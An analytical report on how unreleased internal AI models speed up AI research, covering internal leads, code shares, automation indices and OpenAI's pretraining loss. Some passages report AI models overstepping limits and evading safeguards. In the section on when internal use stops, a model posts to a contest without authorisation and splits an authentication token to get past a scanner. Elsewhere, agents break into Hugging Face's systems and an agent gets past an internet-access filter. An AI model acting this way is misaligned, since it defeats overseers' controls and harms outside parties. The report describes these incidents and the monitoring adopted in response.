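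OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method. They used it in six later record entries, one of which came from Claude Opus 4.7, run by the company Prime Intellect, so an unreleased OpenAI model contributed to a result by a public Anthropic model. The contest is small, and a method that helps there may not help in a large training run. This is still a rare documented case of an unreleased model finding a training improvement that others could check and use.

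OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in September, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A company that cancels a release may still let staff use the model, in which case its internal lead keeps growing, or it may end internal use too, in which case the model no longer speeds up research.

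OpenAI also had not released the model behind the 722 mathematics manuscripts it published in October 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis presented that November came from an unreleased research model too. Results like these show that a model was working by a certain date, but it may have been working much earlier. They are weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, because a proof in number theory does not by itself make the next model better. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether the same models also write training code or design experiments.

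### How withheld models distort the average

An average time in internal use before release that is calculated only from released models leaves out every model a company has kept in-house. Suppose a company releases three models after 4, 6 and 8 weeks of internal use, and a fourth is still in-house after 20 weeks. The average for the released models is 6 weeks. Including the fourth at 20 weeks raises the average to 9.5 weeks, and it will keep rising until the company releases that model or stops using it.

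Statisticians call the fourth observation censored, meaning that they know only a lower limit for its duration. The same problem arises in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. The standard solution is to estimate the share of cases still ongoing after each number of weeks, instead of averaging only the finished ones. Outsiders can't do this properly for AI models because they don't know how many unreleased models there are or when staff started using each one.

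The bias can also create a false trend. For example, a company might start using a new model every month and release the models alternately after one month and after five, so that the true average lead is always three months. At the end of the year, the only models from the past four months that have come out are those with a one-month lead, so the recent average appears to be one month. Older models have all come out, and their average is three months. Leads therefore seem to have fallen by two-thirds, although the company has changed nothing.

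Adding every internal model to the average would cause a different error. A company may train dozens of exploratory versions that a few researchers try for a day, and these would outweigh the few models that staff rely on. A better average for studying the speed of research would weight each model by how much work it does, so Model 2 would count heavily and Model 1 hardly at all. Companies have not published usage figures detailed enough to calculate this.

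A company with no plan to release a model can also change its mind. Despite its position on Mythos in April, Anthropic released Fable 5 a couple of months later, with safeguards against misuse. If Anthropic releases a model derived from Model 2, observers will have to decide whether that release ends Model 2's lead or whether the new model has its own lead. Further training could make the two models quite different, and a company that wants to avoid the question can give the new model a different name.

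### When internal use stops

Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model was interrupted, whereas the illustrations so far assume that use is continuous once it begins. During limited use, staff saw behaviour that the company's tests had missed, including the unauthorised post to the NanoGPT contest. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a credential for accessing a system. The model split the token in two so that the scanner would not recognise it, then reassembled it later.

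OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Limited access had resumed several weeks before the July post. OpenAI gives no dates for the withdrawal, so its length is unknown. The withdrawal period still counts toward the model's internal lead, even though researchers could not use the model during that time.

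The new safeguards also continue to slow work, because each false alarm pauses it until someone reviews the alarm. A model designed to run unattended for days is less useful if it has to wait overnight for a researcher to approve the next step. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

A pause in training affects AI-assisted research by making staff wait longer for a better model, though they keep the ones they have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also delayed its largest planned frontier training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused higher-risk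 reinforcement learning on pre-release models for several weeks. It resumed most of this training after adding a classifier, but kept some environments closed until someone could review them by hand.

OpenAI's pause in late September was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter that restricted its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Tool use lets a model run code, search files and launch experiments, so such a pause affects current research as well as the next model. Staff can still use less capable models, but they lose much of the benefit of having the newest one early.

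Such a pause slows the loop more when the cycle is short. If every other step has to wait, a two-week pause adds about 8 per cent to a six-month cycle and about 23 per cent to a two-month cycle. These are upper limits, because researchers can use the time to design experiments, analyse old results or run training that the pause doesn't cover. Anthropic kept much of its training going, and Axios reported in August that the company was not slowing its development broadly.

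A pause in training and a cancelled release are hard to tell apart from outside, because both lengthen the gap before the next public model. A training pause delays research, but a company that cancels a release may still have the model and be using it to build the next one. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused much of its work with its most capable models within about a week of each other, so the missing October release is poor evidence of how much the research slowed.

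### Whether leads are growing or shrinking

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* concludes that the period of exclusive internal use has become shorter. It compares six months for GPT-4 with three weeks of testing by outsiders for GPT-5. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the six months is an estimate of the whole internal period, while the three weeks is only part of one. GPT-5 could also have been used internally for six months before release, with METR testing it near the end.

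Anthropic's Fable 5.1 is the better evidence for shorter leads, because any version trained on data from June had a lead of at most three months. That is no more than half of GPT-4's, if the six-month figure for GPT-4 is right. But one model from each of two companies is too little to establish a trend, especially since GPT-4 was OpenAI's flagship of 2023 and Fable 5.1 was a modest update to an existing line. An update needs less new testing and probably fewer new safeguards.

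The evidence that models are being used internally for longer before release comes from models that have no release date. Outsiders know of more such models in 2026 than in earlier years, and some are heavily used. But outsiders also have better information than before. Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every few months, and without the August report few people outside the company would have known about Model 2. A company might have had a similar model in 2024 and never mentioned it.

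The records therefore don't establish whether leads are getting longer or shorter. They are consistent with leads of several weeks to about three months for many of the models that companies release, and with a separate group of models that are still unreleased, so their full leads are not yet known. If there are two such groups, a single average describes neither well. Companies may also be releasing models faster while keeping their best model internal for longer.

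This uncertainty is large compared with the time between recent releases. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. The published dates are consistent with the two models entering use at Anthropic 97 days apart, if Fable 5.2's internal lead was four weeks shorter than Fable 5.1's, or 41 days apart, if it was four weeks longer.

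## What companies report about AI's share of their research

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) is one of the most direct accounts so far of a model helping to build itself, and it lists the tasks the model did. Staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to help train and launch it while customers were still using its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own development

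The early versions helped staff debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and diagnose test results. During training, Codex tracked patterns in the run, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with earlier models'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and files, and to find bugs in how the harness presented information to the model.

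During alpha testing of GPT-5.3-Codex, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was doing per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching programs to count clarifying questions, user reactions and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs and reported its conclusions. A data scientist used it to build new data pipelines for the same tests. During the launch, it adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic rose and fell.

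"Codex" is the name of both a product and several models, and OpenAI explicitly attributes only some of these tasks to GPT-5.3-Codex, including the log analysis, the pipelines and the GPU scaling. GPT-5.2-Codex, which was already public, may have done some of the monitoring.

All of this is engineering and analysis for a training run that people had designed. *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code*, a news article from launch day, says that headlines claiming Codex built itself are overstated and that other software firms use AI for similar work.

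OpenAI doesn't say how much time the early versions saved, but its benchmark results give a rough idea of how much they helped staff compared with the public model, GPT-5.2-Codex. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the finished GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8 per cent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 56.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the scores were 77.3 and 64.0. By this measure, early access helped a good deal with command-line work but made almost no difference to the software engineering tasks, though the early versions were presumably weaker than the finished one.

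### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025.

The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic's software can trace to Claude. People typed less than the remaining 20 per cent, because it includes code that other programs generated and some of Claude's lines that the software missed. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of experimental code, so that estimate may be closer to Claude's share of research code.

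Neither share measures speed. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now approves 100 lines from Claude, Claude's share is 100 per cent but the engineer's output is unchanged. Anthropic therefore also counts output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

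Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes may have been well worth making, but they didn't speed up the next model's development by four years.

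In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Staff had also had the model for at most about five weeks. Because the poll compared Mythos Preview with no AI at all, it doesn't measure the advantage staff had over customers with the best public Claude.

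### Speeding up training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. Engineers have already optimised the code used to train a frontier model, which leaves far less room for improvement. The test is more useful for comparing models, since the starting code and the checks stay the same.

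Anthropic has also tested research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It then showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. This judge preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. The researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases, though. In 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' ideas only about 20 per cent of the time.

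In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of a measured performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That transfer matters most for the research loop, because a method that works only in a small experiment doesn't improve the next model.

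### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

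Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that one Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude assigned the level of AI involvement. A second copy of a model may share the first one's mistakes, such as taking a confident progress report at face value, so this check is weaker than a human audit.

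The size of the jump also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. If Claude was doing nearly enough of many tasks in February to count as leading them, a modest improvement would have moved them all to AL4 within months. The index measures delegation, which can grow without saving time. A researcher who hands over a whole task and then spends a day checking the result has moved it from AL3 to AL4 but may not finish any sooner.

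### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" within a year. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, the company said it had reached that goal. By "research intern" it means a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI doesn't give a success rate that a system must reach to qualify, so outsiders can't check the claim against a fixed standard.

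According to the same post, over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, since an intern may ask for help, but it falls well short of handing over a few days' work and coming back to a finished result.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, from July, reports that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used to write internal code a hundredfold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase shows how quickly the company adopted coding agents, but it does not measure how much more useful code they produced.

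OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November) reports that the median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 by October. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the median climbed steeply from late July and guessed that this was when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it five or six weeks before the release began on 3 September. The date is plausible because OpenAI was already running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models. But a new model with a higher price per token would have raised the median even if researchers used it no more than the old one.

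The November update also reports how often agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The estimates rely on an AI classifier to identify successes, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

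Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, gives 29 per cent for building training and evaluation environments. Those environments feed into the next round of reinforcement learning, so building them is one of the quickest ways a new checkpoint could improve its successor, but agents are still unreliable at it.

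OpenAI also asked its researchers where their main ideas had come from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the update, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few people's recollections, but they cover where ideas come from, which counts of code and agent hours don't measure.

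### Google's code and the models behind the figures

Google was early to publish a figure for AI's share of its code. In October 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is now two years old and covers all of Google, where most engineers don't build AI models. Pichai has since made a more relevant claim, though without a number. According to The Random Archivist's personal blog, *2027*, he said on an earnings call on 28 October 2026 that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster.

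Few of these measures identify which model did the work. The last column below lists what is known from other records about the unreleased models staff could use at the time.

| Measure | Model named by the company | Unreleased models that staff had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex's development, to February 2026 | "Codex", including early GPT-5.3-Codex | Early GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview |
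| Training-code task, May 2025 | Opus 4 (released that month) | Unknown |
| Training-code task, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview (partner firms had it from 7 April) |
| Anthropic code share, May 2026 | None | Mythos Preview |
| R&D Automation Index, August 2026 | None | Model 2, Mythos 5.1 |
| Hundredfold rise in OpenAI's coding compute, to July 2026 | None | The long-horizon model, with limited access |
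| OpenAI research intern, September 2026 | None | GPT-6 Astra until 3 September |
| Google code share, October 2024 | None | Unknown |

Unreleased models therefore probably did a good part of the work counted in the 2026 figures. Without a breakdown by model, outsiders cannot tell how much of that work the latest public model could have done equally well.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

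If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the coding shrinks to 5 per cent of the original time. The other 60 per cent is unchanged, so the project takes 65 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast overall. Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

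As Anthropic's staff merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic estimates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, so people still have to catch the rest. Anthropic's employees also have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them.

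Experiments also limit the speed of research. OpenAI's researchers ran more of them per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company started counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that it can't credit the increase to the agents alone, because its supply of chips also grew a lot in that time. With a fixed supply, the extra experiments would have had to wait for chips.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. If losing 30 per cent of its computing power reduces a team's output by at most 30 per cent, then the agents make a team at most about 1.4 times as productive (1 divided by 0.7). The same calculation for staff gives 1.7. The questions were hypothetical, and people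 may be poor at answering them, but both results are well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for their own output.

### The 2x criterion

Anthropic uses a stricter measure in its safety assessments. It asks whether AI has at least doubled the pace of progress and whether the faster pace has lasted. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up progress. A factor of 2 means that the company achieves in six months what would have taken a year without AI. A single good quarter doesn't meet the criterion, nor does a doubling that comes from buying more chips.

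In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained acceleration of this size. Each researcher could still have become much more productive. If computing power stays fixed and research output rises with the square root of labour, making every researcher four times as productive only doubles the pace of research. If output rises with labour to the power 0.4, the pace increases by a factor of 1.7. These exponents are illustrative. Anthropic also believes the true productivity gain was less than fourfold.

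In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reached a similar view from public evidence. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Anthropic may be close to the criterion. METR estimated in November that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The 1.9 figure reflects all causes of the acceleration, so AI's contribution would be smaller.

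### Naam's argument from real tasks

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how much AI can do in real research. He used the monthly success rates in OpenAI's September post. Agents succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that their success rate falls to 80 per cent on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and found that July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year.

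Naam compared this with two predictions. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each five-point rise in ECI goes with a doubling of METR's time horizon, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The AI 2027 scenario also implied about 11 hours by July 2026. He concluded that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, a much larger shortfall than Cunningham and colleagues found.

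In November Naam repeated the exercise with OpenAI's new data and a similar chart that Google had published with Gemini 4 Argon. *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

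Part of the gap is expected because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert on that code might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI's estimates are for its own kind of work, so the same task may count as several hours on METR's scale and less than an hour on OpenAI's. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three or four times, some of which could arise because people give better models harder tasks.

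Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on his choice of an 80 per cent success rate. Results on longer tasks suggest faster growth. In March, agents succeeded on 23 per cent of tasks of two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks twice as long, so the horizon at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. October's success rate drops by 11 points from one range of task lengths to the next. With another 11-point drop, agents would succeed on 24 per cent of tasks of 8 to 16 hours. The horizon would then have grown fourfold since March, doubling every three and a half months, slightly faster than the four months Anthropic gives for METR's benchmark.

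The extrapolation goes beyond OpenAI's data, and a change in the tasks that researchers delegate could explain some of the rise. But Naam's figures have the same weakness. Success falls so slowly with task length that an error of about 10 points in the measured success rate could double or halve the estimated horizon. The data show fairly clearly that agents are unreliable on real research tasks, but much less clearly how fast this is changing.

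The figures for unaided work also measure independence rather than speed. An agent that needs one correction during an eight-hour task counts as a failure, yet it may have saved the researcher most of a day. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that AI will soon do research without people than against the claim that it speeds up their research now.

Naam's critics have mostly answered with other evidence. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published on Noahpinion, the blog that ran Naam's first essay, lists the writer Theo Jaffee and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas as broadly on his side, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and METR's report on Anthropic as on the other. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within a few years. If so, a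 low success rate today is a poor predictor of next year's rate.

The analogy is imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but the only sure way to find out whether a training method works in a frontier model is to train one. Naam himself expects superhuman AI in fields where checking is easy, including parts of coding. He and Patel disagree mainly about how much of AI research is easy to check.

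Forecasters have moved away from Naam's view. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes how the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano, among others, revised their expectations after METR's report. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. These forecasts rest more on the acceleration at Anthropic than on the success rates at OpenAI and Google. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a company can speed up its research considerably with agents that often fail, provided that the failures waste few resources and its staff notice them.

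### What a six-week lead is worth

If staff get each model six weeks before the public, how much more capable their models are depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rises by 14 to 15 points a year. Six weeks is 11.5 per cent of a year, so the lead would be 1.6 to 1.7 points. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would make the lead 1.9 points.

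A difference of 1.7 ECI points corresponds to a time horizon about 27 per cent longer, assuming the time horizon doubles every five points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, so 1.7 points would raise it by about 16 per cent, though their estimate is probably too high.

The 1.7-point lead is an average over the year, but ability rises in steps. At 15 points a year, a company that releases a model every six months improves by 7.5 points each time. Its staff are 7.5 points ahead of the public for the six weeks before each release and level with the public for the other twenty, so nearly all the benefit comes in those six weeks. A team designing the next training run during those weeks gains much more than one waiting for results. If a company never releases a model, its staff can stay several points ahead for as long as they use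 it.

### How to measure the benefit of early access

No published figure compares the same researchers' use of the newest internal model with their use of the last public one. In one poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. The engineer's model is about two years old, so the researchers might have preferred almost any recent public model as well.

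A company could run the right comparison with its own staff. It would list research tasks in advance and randomly assign each one to the internal model or the public one. The researchers, tools, permissions and computing budget would be the same for both. The company would measure the time until another person had verified the result, so that a model that writes quickly but needs long review doesn't appear faster than it is. If possible, researchers wouldn't know which model they had, because people who expect the internal model to be better may work differently with it.

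Such a test would have to be large because task times in research vary enormously. Many tasks take a third of the median time or three times the median. A company would need roughly 800 tasks per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent gain in speed. If the internal model were 7.5 points better and the 9 per cent estimate held, the gain would be about 90 per cent, and about 40 tasks per model would be enough. The company would need fewer tasks if each researcher worked with both models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents take on so many tasks that either company could collect 800 quickly.

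A comparison of single tasks would still not measure how long researchers wait for chips. A few faster researchers can run extra experiments without slowing anyone down, but if everyone at the company sped up, they would have to wait for each other's experiments to finish. To measure that effect, the company would have to assign the models to entire teams for several months and give each team a fixed share of computing power.

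On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its newest model, Astra, to high-security research environments, which created something close to a natural experiment. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59 per cent. Researchers in effect moved much of their work to other models, and allocation to those models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. OpenAI has not published whether the research slowed down.

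## What OpenAI's published training loss shows about its pace

Code counts and staff surveys measure how much work AI does inside a company, but not how quickly the company's models improve as a result. OpenAI came closer to measuring that speed in November 2026, when it published the pretraining loss of its main models over four years, including one it has not released.

### How pretraining loss works

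Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model takes "I really like" as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The overall loss is the average over all the tokens the model predicted.

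If a model gives "really" a probability of 20 per cent, "like" 50 per cent and "chocolate" 10 per cent, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. If the model gave "chocolate" 20 per cent instead, the loss would be 1.30. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. The first model's perplexity is 4.6, so its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Losses tend to be lower on computer code than on conversation because code is easier to predict, since brackets have to close and the same names recur.

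### Thirteen models on the same code

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on what Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, kept out of the training data. Pachocki writes that loss on held-out data has been OpenAI's main measure of pretraining progress for years. He thinks it will stay useful longer than benchmarks, which new models soon saturate.

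He also links levels of loss to abilities that appeared at about the same point. The probabilities in this table are converted from his figures. They are geometric means, the average that corresponds to the loss.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Models | Abilities OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
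| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A recent model used on open problems | Answers to long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. The table therefore describes what happened and gives little help in predicting what a model at 0.7 will do. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that he expects more new abilities at that level but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

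Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.5, a much larger model from February 2025, was the exception. The loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the unreleased model on the chart has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest public model.

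### The break in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the models' losses by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

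A fit of this kind estimates four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from about a dozen models. The sevenfold ratio is sensitive to the first slope because that slope is close to zero. If the first slope were 0.03 instead of 0.022, the second would be about five times as steep. It is much clearer that the slope increased than by exactly how much.

Cotra and colleagues show the unreleased model on their chart but leave it out of the fit. This is sensible, because the model has no release date. OpenAI's original chart uses the "release or evaluation date", according to Raschka's caption. A public model's release date comes after weeks or months of internal use, while an unreleased model's evaluation date can be as early as OpenAI's first tests. If the fit mixed the two kinds of date, the gap before the unreleased model would look too short and the line too steep.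 Leaving the model out also means the measured acceleration doesn't depend on anything OpenAI has kept in-house.

### Could release dates create the break?

Shrinking internal leads can explain little of this break, although they can make steady progress appear to accelerate. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in the nine months from February to November 2026. At the old rate, the same fall would take 5.3 years. If progress had stayed at the old rate, OpenAI's internal lead would have had to shrink by more than four and a half years in those nine months to produce this fall. The longest known lead for a released OpenAI model is about six months, for GPT-4.

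Smaller changes in lead do affect the size of the acceleration:

| Change in internal lead, February to November 2026 | Time the progress really took | True yearly fall in loss | Multiple of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months shorter | 15 months | 0.094 | 4.3 |
| 3 months shorter | 12 months | 0.117 | 5.3 |
| No change | 9 months | 0.156 | 7.1 |
| 3 months longer | 6 months | 0.234 | 10.6 |

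Release dates are more misleading about when the acceleration began, because a company settles a model's main design before pretraining starts. If a model released in February or March 2026 needed three or four months of pretraining and additional months of preparation, OpenAI's researchers made the improvements behind it in 2025 or earlier. Any explanation of the break has to fit that earlier date.

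### Possible errors in the measurement

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. This makes each score less precise, but OpenAI scored every model on the same code, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would affect them all in much the same way. Chance alone seems unlikely to produce a fall that continues over several models.

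OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 longer tokens, a later model that predicts the code equally well has the same total loss but looks worse, because dividing 910 by 950 gives an average of 0.96.

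If the published loss wasn't corrected for a tokenizer change of this size, it hides some of the progress made before 2026. The old rate would be nearer 0.04 a year, and the new rate about four times that. But GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so its tokenizer can't have caused a fall that started almost two years later. A second tokenizer change in 2026 could lower the loss, but in one step rather than over a series of models. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the loss per character, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.

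The choice of code is harder to correct for. If the snapshot contains recent code, newer models have probably seen more of the software libraries it uses. OpenAI's agents also write a growing share of the company's code, and a model trained on similar AI-written text may predict their code more easily. Companies can also change how much code they include in pretraining, which Raschka gives as an example of the unglamorous work behind recent gains. A model trained on more code would do better on this dataset even if it were no better at predicting prose. Repeating the measurement on other kinds of text would show how much this matters.

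These problems could reduce the sevenfold figure considerably. They are less likely to explain the whole change, because the models with the lowest losses are also much better at tasks that don't depend on OpenAI's codebase, such as mathematics.

### Delayed research and more computing power

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up the research. For about two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a base model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company had also accumulated far more chips than its earlier training runs had used. Once it had fixed pretraining, it could apply the delayed ideas together and then train a few larger models in quick succession.

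The timing is plausible, because gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs usually take three or four. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis that others have to improve on, but doesn't claim to have proved it. gw also criticises Cotra and colleagues for leaving it out of the several hypotheses they discuss. They also describe further data that would help to test those hypotheses.

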